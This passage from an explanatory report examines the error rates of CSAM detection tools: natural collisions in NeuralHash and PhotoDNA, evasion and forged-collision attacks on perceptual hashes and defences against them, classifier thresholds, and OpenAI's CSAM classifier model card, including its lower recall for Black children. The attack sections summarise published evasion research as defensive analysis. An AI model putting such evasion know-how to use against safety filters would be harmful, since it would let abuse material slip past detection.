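Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that NeuralHash's bits are less balanced for faces than for pictures without people. Ideally, each bit is a 1 for about half of all pictures. For pictures without people, each of the 96 bits was a 1 between 35% and 65% of the time, but for faces, 30 bits fell outside that range. Two pictures are more likely to agree by chance on an unbalanced bit. If a bit is a 1 for half of all pictures, two pictures agree on it 50% of the time, but if it is a 1 for 80% of them, they agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

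Uneven bits explain only a small part of the problem, however. If the bits were uneven but independent, the first false match should have come after about 12 trillion faces. It came after about 70,000, so most of the problem must come from bits that vary together. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel checked how often two bits in the same code had the same value, which should be about half the time for independent, evenly balanced bits. For faces, about 14% of the pairs had the same value less than 40% or more than 60% of the time, compared with 0.2% for pictures without people.

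The collection of pictures without people produced no false matches, but it formed only about 20 billion pairs, too few to rule out a very low error rate. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) had already described a larger test. Brad Dwyer, a cofounder of that computer vision company, ran NeuralHash on 1.43 million photographs from ImageNet, a research collection sorted by the objects in the pictures. Dwyer found 595 matches between files that were not exact duplicates. Most were between altered copies of the same photograph, which NeuralHash had correctly recognised, but two were natural collisions, one between a nail and a ski and the other between a hatchet and a nematode worm.

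Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe their work as the first to demonstrate natural collisions in NeuralHash, but Dwyer demonstrated some about three years before the first version of their paper. ImageNet's 1.43 million pictures form about a trillion pairs, so the rate was one false match per 500 billion comparisons, about 300 times lower than for the celebrity portraits. At ImageNet's rate, one would expect only 0.04 false matches among the pictures without people, so finding none was by far the most likely result.

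Apple's test suggests an even lower rate for general photographs. Apple (2021) reported three false matches when it checked 100 million photographs that were not CSAM against hashes from NCMEC's collection, or about one per 33 million. Apple did not say how many hashes the list contained, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate per comparison. But at the rate found for celebrity portraits, a list of about 50 hashes would have produced three false matches, and NCMEC's list was surely far longer. Apple also found no false matches among about 500,000 images of legal adult material, presumably nearly all showing people.

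This is good evidence that the portraits are an unusually hard case. The pictures on the hash list matter as much as the users' pictures, because a tightly framed face is most likely to match another tightly framed face. However, Apple produced its figures itself, and the error rate for a small group of the 100 million photographs could be much higher than the average.

Apple planned for a much higher false-match rate than it measured. It assumed one false match per million photographs and required 30 matching photographs in an account before its staff could review any of them. This was the basis for its claim that it would wrongly flag an account less than once in a trillion, which is a rate per account and cannot be compared with a rate per picture. For celebrity portraits and a list of a million, the rate of one in 1,600 is about 600 times the rate Apple assumed. But if false matches were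 independent, an account would still need around 9,000 such portraits for the chance of 30 false matches to reach one in a trillion. They might well not be independent, since a parent with thousands of similar photographs of the same child could get several false matches to the same entry.

No public test of PhotoDNA on general photographs is as large as Apple's or Dwyer's. Steinebach found no false matches at thresholds of 150 or 175, but made far fewer comparisons. One test compared 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses with each other (about two million pairs), and another compared 600 randomly chosen photographs with 160,000 everyday scenes (about 96 million pairs). Even at the rate Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found for faces at the looser threshold, the expected number of false matches across both tests is only 0.16, so the two studies are compatible. Steinebach had warned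 that real services might need a stricter threshold because they make many more comparisons.

Steinebach's closest pairs also show that what counts as a false match is not always obvious. The closest pair, at a distance of 50, was a colour and a black-and-white version of one photograph. The next, at 221, seemed to be two photographs from the same series. Other pairs showed giraffes in the same scene with their heads in different positions. If one of the giraffe photographs were on a list, services would differ on whether the others should match.

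None of these tests used generated pictures. If a service scanned its finished pictures as well as its uploads, generated portraits would probably cause false matches at roughly the same rate as real ones, because the hashes depend on how a picture looks. But a newly generated picture will almost never be a true match for one on the list, so most flags on finished portraits could be wrong even if the false positive rate is low.

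### What the companies confirmed, and what remains unknown

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel sent their findings to Apple and Microsoft before publishing. They report that Apple reproduced their results "without exception", acknowledged the problems and was looking into solutions. They describe their discussions with Microsoft as constructive and state that their PhotoDNA results are accurate for the version now in use. This removes the objection that the leaked code might be out of date or behave differently from the real product.

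Apple confirmed the NeuralHash results on these collections, but this does not establish how often a real service would flag an innocent user. Both companies' responses are known only through the researchers, and neither company appears to have published its own reply about natural collisions. Separately, CyberInsider reported in March 2026 that Microsoft had confirmed that some forged-collision and evasion attacks from a related study worked on the current PhotoDNA.

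The largest remaining uncertainty is how much CSAM resembles the celebrity portraits. Most of the faces in CelebA look straight at the camera, with little around them, and more than 70% of the pictures show white people. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations with access to CSAM to help them test the software on it, but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper. They accept that real material may have "somewhat lower error rates". The results from ImageNet and Apple suggest that the rates could be far lower, at least for NeuralHash. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also consider Meta's reported false positive rate of 0.12% after appeals to be in line with their estimates, but a rate that depends on appeals is not comparable with a rate per picture checked.

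The error rate also depends heavily on the threshold. PhotoDNA's rate of false matches differs by a factor of 32 between thresholds of 150 and 175. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also tried adding up the plain differences between codes, with a threshold from another study, and report worse results for PhotoDNA. The settings that services use are not public. A service could be using a stricter setting than any of these, which would mean fewer false matches and more misses.

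The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* objects that critics of scanning never specify how many errors would be acceptable. It notes that speed cameras and airport scanners also make mistakes, which people handle with safeguards. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who demands a perfect detector. But a company can't decide how many reviewers it needs if its only estimate of the error rate might be wrong by a factor of a million, depending on what "one in 50 billion" refers to.

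Services that already run PhotoDNA could supply a better estimate without giving researchers access to any CSAM. They would need to publish how many pictures they checked, how long the list was, which threshold they used, and how many matches their reviewers rejected. These figures would give a false match rate for ordinary uploads if reviewers looked at every match, but not the number of listed pictures the software missed.

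## Hash matching under deliberate attack

The false matches among the celebrity portraits were accidents. People can also cause errors on purpose by exploiting the tolerance for small changes that makes perceptual hashing useful.

Compression changed only one bit of the lake photograph's code. An adversary looks for a change that a person would hardly notice but that moves the code past the threshold. Similar pictures have similar codes, so an adversary who can see the codes can tell whether an attempt moved the code closer to the threshold.

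A higher threshold makes escape harder but also matches more unrelated pictures. Jain, Crețu and de Montjoye (2022) studied this trade-off for scanning in private messaging in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, and estimated that thresholds high enough to hinder their attack would probably flag more than a billion images a day. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, adding altered copies to the hash list did not stop the attack either. The alterations varied so much that listing one altered copy did little to help detect the next.

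### Hidden images and forged matches

Evasion means deliberately altering an image so that a detector misses it. It harms the people the hash list is meant to protect, because a picture of someone's abuse can keep circulating after investigators have listed it. The service gets no sign that anything went wrong. If a listed photograph gets past an image generator's upload scan, someone could use it to generate new pictures.

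A forged collision is a match that someone deliberately creates between different-looking images. It harms whoever uploads the harmless picture, who may have received it from someone else and not know that it matches anything. *CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have forged collisions for PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash in laboratory tests. It also warns that an attacker could use forged collisions to overload a detection system with false alarms.

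A forger needs a target, so keeping the hash list secret helps. Ofcom notes that many published attacks require a copy of the hash function, an entry from the list or the picture behind an entry. Secrecy protects less against people who already have listed pictures, since they can compute the hashes themselves if they also have the hash function.

Apple's 2021 plan added a second, independent perceptual hash to reject harmless pictures that someone had altered to match under NeuralHash. It would have run on Apple's servers once an account passed the threshold of 30 matches. Employees would then have looked at low-resolution copies of the remaining pictures before reporting anyone. Apple dropped the plan, so there is no record of how well these checks work in practice.

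Someone could also tamper with the hash list by altering a picture before submitting it, so that its hash matches that of a chosen harmless picture. Apple's safeguard was to use only hashes that at least two child-safety organisations, under separate governments, had supplied independently.

Human review is probably the most dependable safeguard against forged collisions, because the reviewer sees a harmless picture and rejects the match. But it takes the reviewer's time and shows an innocent person's picture to a stranger. Digital Watch's *UK proposes hash-matching rules to combat intimate image abuse in search results* describes Ofcom's 2026 proposal that search services that match intimate images use human review, remove mistaken entries, and check precision and recall at least every six months.

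A second hash and human review don't catch evasion, because they check only images that have already matched. A recall check could reveal it, but only if the testers include copies altered in the ways people actually use to avoid a match.

### Two evaluations that disagree

Jain and colleagues reported that they could alter more than 99.9% of their test images to evade matching while preserving the content. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) objected in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* that earlier evaluations ignored practical limits. An attacker who has unlimited attempts and doesn't mind ruining the picture may always succeed. They therefore limited both the visible distortion and the number of times an attacker may submit a picture to the hash function.

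| | Jain and colleagues | Madden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes tested | Five, including PDQ | PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash |
| Access to the algorithm | Inputs and outputs only, for the main result | Inputs and outputs only |
| Queries allowed per image | Up to 8 million | 5,000 |
| Distortion allowed | Measured but not capped | Capped at 0.1 on a normalised scale |
| Images tested | 10,000 | 100 |
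| Images that escaped | Over 99.9% | PhotoDNA 92%, NeuralHash 28%, PDQ 1% |

Madden and colleagues conclude that all three hash designs they tested show "notable robustness". That is hard to reconcile with their finding that 92 of the 100 images evaded PhotoDNA under the most successful attack. In their appendix, they are more careful and describe only PDQ and NeuralHash as robust.

Even for those two, the conclusion depends on a demanding definition of escape. An image counted as escaping only if at least 30% of the bits in its code changed, because most pairs of distinct pictures differ by more than that. But an evader only has to push the code past the match threshold, not make it as different as an unrelated picture's. The results Madden and colleagues report for smaller changes are much worse for the defender.

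| Bits that had to change | PhotoDNA | NeuralHash | PDQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 99% | 64% |
| 20% | 100% | 77% | 10% |
| 30% | 92% | 28% | 1% |

At PDQ's recommended threshold, about 12% of the hash's bits, between 10% and 64% of the images would have escaped detection, well above the headline figure of 1%. For NeuralHash, Yang and colleagues use a threshold of 20 of 96 bits (about 21%), at which most of the images would have escaped.

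The PhotoDNA figures may instead be too high, because Madden and colleagues counted differing bits, which is a poor measure for this design. If each of the 144 numbers in a PhotoDNA code rose by 1, and the numbers were spread evenly over their range, about a quarter of the bits would change. Yet the Euclidean distance would be only 12, far below the recommended thresholds of 150 to 175. Some of the images counted as escaping might therefore still have matched in a real service. PhotoDNA can be evaded, since Microsoft has confirmed, according to CyberInsider, that some attacks work on the current version, but the 92% is not a reliable estimate of how often evasion succeeds.

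PDQ is the only design that appears in both studies, and the number of queries seems to explain most of the difference in its results. Madden and colleagues quote a result from the earlier study in which 73% of images escaped PDQ with up to 8 million queries per image, 1,600 times as many as they allowed in their own tests. The 30% standard and the level of distortion were the same. The two teams used different attacks, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that PDQ holds up fairly well against a few thousand queries and badly against a few million.

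This fits Madden and colleagues' explanation that small changes to a picture also flip some hash bits more or less at random, so a single query doesn't reliably show whether an attempt helped. An attacker with enough queries can presumably overcome much of that noise.

They also argue that an evader has to aim for a particular code to avoid accidentally matching another entry in the hash list, and all their attempts to do this failed. This is a minor obstacle because accidental matches are rare. Even among the celebrity portraits, only about one picture in 20,000 would accidentally match a list of a million entries at PhotoDNA's stricter threshold.

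### Defences and what they cost

Madden and colleagues propose randomly flipping a tenth of the bits in each code. Under their 30% standard, this cut the share of images evading PhotoDNA from 92% to 27%, and NeuralHash from 28% to 2%. However, if a service using PDQ compared these noisier codes with its list, even an unaltered copy would differ from its entry by about 26 bits. The recommended matching threshold is 31 bits, which would leave only about 5 for compression and other ordinary changes.

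In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) strengthened eight neural-network hashes, including NeuralHash, without retraining them. Their software adds random noise to both the incoming picture and the listed one, compares the two, repeats this many times and takes the majority decision. This makes the result less sensitive to a small alteration that would have changed the result of a single comparison. They combine this with hardening, a slight alteration made to a picture before publication so that later copies match it more firmly.

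The tests covered attackers with two levels of access. One knew the hash, the threshold and the defence in full. The other could make up to 1,500 queries and saw a similarity score each time. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| | Full knowledge | Limited access |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.6% | 20.6% |
| Repeated noisy comparison | 43.8% | 18.0% |
| Repeated noisy comparison and hardening | 11.8% | 1.3% |

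These averages cover three strengths of alteration. With both parts of the defence in place, the attacker with full knowledge succeeded 0.09% of the time at the weakest strength and 30.8% at the strongest, which clearly degraded the pictures.

Hardening provides most of the protection against an attacker with limited access, but it has to happen before publication, so it comes too late for abuse images already circulating. For those, a service would have only the repeated noisy comparison, which barely helps against such an attacker. Even that would be awkward to arrange, because the software adds noise to the listed picture itself, which a company is usually not allowed to possess. NCMEC or another list keeper would have to compute many noisy codes for every entry and share them.

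The defence has other drawbacks. The tests used 100 noisy comparisons to reach a decision and 5,000 more to support a mathematical guarantee, whereas an ordinary service makes one comparison. Some hashes also became worse at recognising copies after ordinary edits. The share of copies missed rose from 0% to 7.7% for NeuralHash and from 0.5% to 23.6% for another design, SSCD. Hardening also visibly changed the texture of images for some hashes, though barely for others. The operator of an image generator could harden its pictures before release, which would help it recognise any that a reviewer later banned, but it would have to alter every picture even though few would be banned.

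The guarantee is much narrower than the test results. It covers only alterations below a certain size, which cannot turn a match into a miss whatever method the attacker uses. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which has about 786,000 colour values, that means changing fewer than 6,000 of them by a single step on the scale from 0 to 255. Even the weakest attacks in the tests made changes more than 100 times larger, so the low success rates rest on experiment alone, and a better attack could raise them. Seven of the eight hashes reached the same guaranteed size, but they may not be equally robust, because that size is the largest that 5,000 comparisons can establish at the chosen level of noise.

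Yang and colleagues tried to build the guarantee into the hash by training neural networks to imitate PhotoDNA and PDQ, penalising them for the worst error that any small alteration could cause. For the imitation of PhotoDNA, they proved that none of the test photographs could evade matching if the attacker changed each colour value by no more than 8 steps. For the imitation of PDQ, tested on handwritten digits, they could also rule out forged collisions for about 95% of the images. Training on the photographs took about six hours on a single graphics processor, five times as long as ordinary training, which is manageable for a service that needs to do it only once.

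These results come from images of 64 by 64 pixels or smaller. Sun and colleagues later tested the same hashes on larger pictures, where the imitation of PhotoDNA wrongly matched 5.9% of unrelated pairs and the imitation of PDQ matched all of them. They applied one threshold to all eight hashes, which may not have suited these two. Still, at a 5.9% rate, each picture would have about 59,000 false matches on a list of a million.

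The threshold also matters in Yang and colleagues' own tests. They count two PDQ codes as a match if they differ by up to 90 bits, nearly three times the recommended 31, which makes evasion much harder. Even if every bit were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, two unrelated codes would match about once in 850,000 comparisons. Most harmless pictures would therefore match at least one entry on a list of a million.

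Training a hash to resist known attacks, without guaranteeing its robustness, has not been enough either. Singhi, Gupta and Struppek trained *DINOHash*, a 2025 design for tracing AI-generated images, to resist adversaries. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the attacker with full knowledge evaded it every time, and the attacker with limited access evaded it in 15.6% of attempts.

### What an attacker can see at a hosted generator

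None of these evaluations tested an image generation service, and Ofcom wrote in 2022 that there was little evidence on whether laboratory attacks would work at the scale of real systems. The attackers in the main tests also saw a code or a similarity score after each attempt, whereas someone using a hosted generator sees only whether the service released an image. A refusal could come from the prompt filter, a hash match, a classifier or the safety reasoning model, so the user learns very little about how close a picture came to the match threshold.

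The provider can also limit attempts. Five thousand attempts from one account would be easy to notice, and at ten seconds each, 8 million would take about two and a half years. For CSAM the practical limit may be far lower, since a single failed attempt with a picture on the hash list could get the user banned and reported.

Jain and colleagues studied client-side scanning, which is much more favourable to the attacker. Detection runs on the user's own device instead of the provider's servers, so the user can take the software apart and test it privately. Ofcom says that providers can often detect attacks on their own servers and respond, but that attacks on a user's device are considerably harder to counter.

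However, a limit on attempts works only if the attacker has to practise on the service. PDQ is open source, and researchers have obtained copies of PhotoDNA and NeuralHash, so an attacker could practise elsewhere without the provider knowing. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of client-side scanning by Harold Abelson and other security researchers, cites work in which Hao and colleagues evaded server-side scanning with few queries and no access to the scanner. It also warns that an alteration that fools one perceptual hash is likely to fool many others.

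A provider that relies on a widely available hash should therefore assume that a determined attacker knows roughly how it works, even if the list and the threshold stay secret. A private design would be safer in this respect, but it would not get the public scrutiny that, as Ofcom points out, could help developers reduce accidental errors.

Uploads are much more exposed to evasion than generated images, because a user controls every pixel of an upload but can't alter the model's output before it is checked. Forged collisions are also mainly a problem for uploads. Someone could alter a harmless picture so that it matches a listed hash, then circulate it, and other people might submit it for editing. Staff who check flagged pictures before reporting anyone should catch the false match.

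An altered photograph that escapes the hash scan at upload still looks much the same to a person. The service can also use a classifier or a safety reasoning model to check the content of the photograph and of any picture made from it.

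## How classifiers judge images that are on no list

An image classifier does not need a hash list because it scores an image on patterns it learned from labelled examples. Its mistakes therefore depend largely on those examples.

### From picture to score

The classifier first reduces the picture to features, which are numbers that measure how strongly certain visual patterns appear in it. Real classifiers use hundreds of features, most of which have no simple name. Suppose a small detector for red bicycles uses only two, each between 0 and 1. One measures how clearly the picture contains two thin circles side by side, and the other how much bright red is near them.

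The classifier multiplies each feature's value by a weight that it learned in training, adds the results, and converts the total into a score. Suppose the weights are 4 for circles and 3 for red, and the classifier subtracts 5 from every total. The picture of the dog and the red bicycle beside the canal has 0.9 for circles and 0.8 for red, so its total is 3.6 + 2.4 − 5, or 1. The usual conversion is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−total)), which turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 1 becomes a score of 0.73.

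| Picture | Circles | Red | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bicycle on the canal railing | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Round red spectacles | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Red bicycle half hidden by a tree | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| Blue bicycle | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector correctly flags the canal picture, wrongly flags the spectacles and misses the half-hidden bicycle. A threshold of 0.2 would catch that bicycle but also flag the blue one. A threshold of 0.72 would let the spectacles through, with almost no margin. These two features barely distinguish the spectacles from a bicycle, so improving the features would help more than adjusting the threshold.

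Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 200 of 10,000 pictures show red bicycles and that the detector flags 180 of them at a threshold of 0.5. Other thresholds might give these results, which show the trade-off.

| Threshold | Red bicycles flagged | Other pictures flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 192 | 490 | 96% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 180 | 98 | 90% | 65% |
| 0.8 | 140 | 10 | 70% | 93% |

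Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 12 more bicycles but also wrongly flags 392 more images. That many errors may be acceptable for blocking images, but probably not for reporting users.

Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes a similar process for a commercial classifier that Hive, a moderation company, built with Thorn. The software converts an image into an embedding, a list of numbers describing it, then permanently deletes the original and classifies the embedding, so Hive does not have to store any CSAM. Hive's *CSAM Detection API Reference* gives a sample result of 0.98 for CSAM, 0.01 for pornography and 0.01 for everything else. The scores always add up to 1, but a CSAM score of 0.98 does not mean that 98% of the images with that score are illegal. On a service with very little CSAM, most images with that score could be harmless.

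### Training on confirmed abuse images

Tech Policy Press describes two main ways to build a classifier for new CSAM. A developer can train it on images that an organisation such as NCMEC or the IWF has confirmed as CSAM, or avoid training on illegal material by combining separate models for nudity and age.

A classifier trained on confirmed images can learn signs of abuse beyond nudity and apparent age. The main difficulty is getting access to those images, because a developer needs an arrangement with an organisation that may lawfully hold them. OpenAI worked with NCMEC, and Thorn trained its classifier partly on data from NCMEC's CyberTipline. Few companies can make such arrangements, which presumably helps explain why so few of these classifiers are on sale. If the definition of a banned image changes, the developer may also have to relabel examples and retrain the model.

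Many of the errors probably come from gaps in the archive. It contains material that someone detected, reported and confirmed, so it may have few examples of abuse that earlier tools tended to miss. A classifier trained on it could miss the same kinds of images. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as the British police's Child Abuse Image Database, to perform differently, so OpenAI's error rates are a poor guide to other organizations' error rates.

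### Combining nudity detection with age estimation

The proxy design flags a picture if one model detects nudity and another estimates that someone in it is a child. A developer can train both models on lawful material, which makes this design much easier to build.

The combination misses a picture if either model fails to detect its signal. If each model has a recall of 90% and their errors are independent, together they catch only 81% of the pictures that contain both signals. They also miss abuse images that lack one of the signals, which Tech Policy Press gives as the design's main weakness.

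The combined result can also be wrong when both models are right. A detector that looks separately for "red" and "bicycle" will flag a blue bicycle beside a red door. Similarly, a proxy that scores the whole picture may combine signals from two different people. Checking each person separately would reduce this problem, but only if the software can match each signal to the right person.

Some public evidence covers the nudity half of this design. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three classifiers for "not safe for work" images, a category that covers sexual, violent and otherwise offensive pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator, came with one of them as an output check that replaced any flagged picture with a black one. That check needs no training of its own. It compares the picture's embedding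 with the embeddings of 17 undisclosed concepts and flags the picture if any of them is close enough. This resembles hash matching, but with a list of concepts instead of known pictures.

Leu and colleagues used only photographs that they treated as harmless, so every flag counted as an error. Among 11,685 pictures without people, the Stable Diffusion check flagged 131 (1.1%), and the other two classifiers flagged 10 and 1. The classifier that flagged only one of these pictures flagged 7.5% of the photographs of people gathered from the web. Some of those photographs may have been borderline, since the web collection had fairly loose rules about what to include.

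All three classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities such as eating or playing sport. The largest gap was 17.9 percentage points, for the classifier that made only one error on pictures without people. If that gap and the classifier's overall rate of 7.5% cover the same photographs, it wrongly flagged about 19% of the pictures of women and 1% of those of men. Pixel maps showed that women's faces contributed heavily to the wrong flags.

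The classifiers also tended to falsely flag images of younger people more often. This is a problem for a proxy because young adults are also the adults an age estimator is most likely to mistake for minors. An ordinary photograph of a young woman could therefore be wrongly flagged by the classifier and wrongly judged to show a minor. Leu and colleagues did not test age estimators or a complete proxy, so the size of this effect is unknown. They also could not measure how many offensive images the classifiers missed, because they had no properly labelled collection of such images.

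### Applying a written policy

For its final check, OpenAI uses a safety reasoning model that works from written rules. If the service decided to allow red bicycles on road signs, an ordinary classifier would probably need new labelled pictures to learn the exception, while a reasoning model might need only an extra sentence in its policy.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that a bioweapons expert judged a few of the model's images accurate enough to potentially help a novice make dangerous substances. OpenAI wrote a version of its biology policy specifically for images, which its safety reasoning model now applies to every input and output.

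Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes how OpenAI trained an internal tool of this kind, called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI gave the model labelling tasks with written policies, rewarded consistent judgements and taught it to explain its judgements. OpenAI can update the policy faster than it could retrain a classifier, but each judgement takes more computing power and time.

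A reasoning model can misread the picture, or read it correctly and misapply the rule. A vague rule can also produce different verdicts on similar pictures. Applying several policies at once adds to the difficulty. If a model is right 95% of the time on each of five policies, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 77% of the time. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a test that gave a model credit for an item only if it answered correctly under every policy supplied. OpenAI's specialised models beat GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger general model, on this test, but the items were texts, so the result is weak evidence of how well such models judge pictures.

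The safety reasoning model caught 87.3% of the generated pictures that broke OpenAI's policies in one mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 76.9% in another. Another model decided, by consensus of ten judgements, which pictures broke the policies, so the test could have missed errors that both models shared.

A developer can write a CSAM policy without any illegal images, but needs confirmed examples to measure how often the model applies the policy correctly.

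### What OpenAI's model card covers

A model card is a short document that describes how a developer built a model, what it is for and how well it performs. OpenAI (2026) published its *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* on 16 November, together with the classifier. NCMEC helped to design the classifier, and its past cases supplied the data for training and testing.

The classifier has one signal for suspected CSAM and a separate one for whether that material may be AI-generated. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI describes it as the first broadly available classifier with the second signal. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) adds that this signal can help staff decide which images to review first. It is probably most useful for uploads, where a photograph may show a child who needs help now. A service checking the output of its own image generator already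 knows that every picture is AI-generated.

OpenAI evaluated the classifier offline and online. An offline evaluation uses labelled images kept out of training. The card also covers deduplication, the removal of repeated images. This matters a great deal for CSAM because the same pictures circulate for years. If copies of one picture were in both the training and test data, the classifier could score well by memorising it, and the measured recall would be higher than its recall on new images.

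ROOST reports that the card gives results for photographs and AI-generated images, and breaks performance down by age, race and sex. The classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups. OpenAI had not tested it on video. The company says that a score alone cannot establish that an image shows abuse, and that experts need to review the image.

An online evaluation uses real traffic, in this case images uploaded to ChatGPT. The card explains why precision can be very different there, and the bicycle detector shows how large the difference can be. Suppose it catches 90% of red bicycles and wrongly flags 1% of other pictures. In a test collection of 5,000 red bicycles and 5,000 other pictures, it makes 4,500 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, so its precision is 99%. On a service where only one picture in 10,000 shows a red bicycle, the same detector makes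 90 correct flags and 9,999 wrong ones per million pictures, so its precision is 0.9%.

### What 48% fewer flags means

In the online evaluation, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier made 48% fewer flags than the old tool while catching roughly the same number of abusive images. The company also reported that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. The two figures are consistent, because catching the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags makes precision 1 / 0.52, or about 1.92, times as high.

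The comparison also limits how many of the old tool's flags can have been correct. The new classifier's 0.52F flags include all A abusive images, so A cannot be more than 52% of F. At least about 48% of the old tool's flags on these uploads were therefore wrong. This figure is approximate because the comparison relies on the phrase "roughly the same number". The table shows three possibilities for every 1,000 flags by the old tool.

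| Old tool's precision | Abusive images found by each tool | Wrong flags, old tool | Wrong flags, new classifier | New classifier's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 900 | 420 | 19% |
| 25% | 250 | 750 | 270 | 48% |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 20 | 96% |

Wrong flags fall by more than 48% in every row, because only wrong flags disappear. It is also fairer to compare the tools at the same number of abusive images flagged than at the same threshold, since a score of 0.5 could mean something different for each tool.

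The existing tool in this comparison may be Thorn's classifier, which OpenAI was running on uploads in 2025, but it could also be one of OpenAI's own. Even if the totals were similar, the two tools may have found different images. In that case, a service that ran both would catch more than either tool alone, but it would also wrongly flag more images.

Most people who upload a picture to ChatGPT are probably not trying to get past a filter, so these results may not apply to the final check on an image generator's output. Newsroom America also reports tests by three early partners. Two of them, fal and invideo AI, run generation platforms, so their results are more relevant here, though the flagged images may have included uploads as well as generated pictures.

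Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This approximates the classifier's precision at a high threshold. Precision for all CSAM could be somewhat higher, since flagged images already on a hash list would not count as new. The figure excludes flags with lower scores, which would presumably be wrong more often, and it doesn't measure how many abusive images the classifier missed.

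At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This measures the classifier's accuracy much less directly than fal's figure does, because a ban also depends on the company's rules and on what else the user has done. A correct flag might not lead to a ban, and a user whose picture was legal might be banned for breaking another rule. The lower figure is therefore weak evidence that the classifier performed worse at invideo AI than at fal.

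The remaining partner, SafetyKit, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This recall figure suggests that the classifier can recognise more than photographs, but it covers only one kind of material and does not measure how often the classifier wrongly flags harmless drawings.

### Lower recall for Black children

The model card's most troubling result is that the classifier missed a larger share of abusive images tagged as Black than of those from other racial groups. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main CSAM signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups.

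If the test images resemble those on real services, the classifier gives Black children considerably less protection. This gap could be invisible in the overall recall figure, especially if images tagged as Black were a small part of the test. The tags are also rough, since OpenAI reported performance by estimated race, and Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance.

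OpenAI has not established what explains the whole gap, and Rodriguez and colleagues call on the company to investigate. The training images may have included too few Black children, in which case more examples would help. The abusive images tagged as Black may also have differed in other ways, such as picture quality, and more examples might then do little.

The audit by Leu and colleagues found that classifiers made more false flags on people with lighter skin, which could have a similar origin. A classifier that generally gives lower scores to pictures of people with darker skin would make fewer false flags on them and also miss more of the banned images. This is only a possible explanation, because the two studies tested different classifiers for different categories.

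Lowering the threshold for every picture would catch more of the missed images, but would also wrongly flag more images of all groups. Lowering it only for pictures of Black children might close the gap in recall, but the service would then have to guess the race of the people in each picture, which would introduce errors and raise obvious objections. Retraining the classifier is better if OpenAI can get suitable training images.

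Other tools may well have the same problem. Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind* reports that researchers including Claudia Peersman of the University of Bristol found that existing CSAM detection tools often perform worse for victims from underrepresented backgrounds.

### What Thorn, Google and Hive publish

In their public disclosures, platforms name Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API far more often than any other outside classifiers for new CSAM, according to Tech Policy Press. Neither has a published model card.

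Thorn's *Safer Impact Report 2026* counts more than 3.84 million files that its classifiers flagged as potential new CSAM in 2025. That count includes any files flagged by mistake, which would number about 38,000 if 99% of the flags were correct and about 1.9 million if half were.

Thorn's *2025 Impact Report* adds that clients processed 415.3 billion files that year. If the classifiers had checked every file, they would have flagged about one in 108,000, so the false positive rate would have been very low even if every flag had been wrong. But many clients may have used only hash matching on some of their files, so the classifiers may have checked far fewer. Recall also can't be estimated from these totals.

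Thorn's *Expert-backed solutions for CSE text and CSAM detection* explains that clients can choose a "precision level" for the classifier. This lets them set a threshold without interpreting raw scores. However, precision depends on the base rate, so a level that Thorn has calibrated on its own test images may not hold on a client's service.

An older news story, *New AI tool detects child sexual abuse material with ‘99% precision’*, gave such a figure for Safer in its headline. The imaginary bicycle detector also reached 99% precision on a collection that was half bicycles, but fell below 1% on traffic where bicycles were rare. Without the base rate of the test, readers can't tell whether a tool with 99% precision is excellent or would overwhelm its reviewers.

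Hive has disclosed less. In Ars Technica's *Child safety org launches AI model* (2024), its chief executive, Kevin Guo, said that extensive testing had substantially reduced both kinds of error, but declined to share the figures. He argued that platforms would not want a tool that was wrong in 99 flags out of 100. This is reasonable, since customers would certainly notice so many wrong flags. But they would be much less likely to notice misses, so commercial pressure does little to ensure good recall.

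| | What a client receives | What the developer has published about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A CSAM score and a separate signal for AI-generated CSAM | A model card with precision, recall and results by group |
| Thorn | Category labels and an adjustable precision level | Numbers of files flagged, but no model card |
| Google | A priority for human review | No model card |
| Hive | Three scores that add up to 1 | No model card; declined to share error figures in 2024 |

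### Arguments for and against publishing error rates

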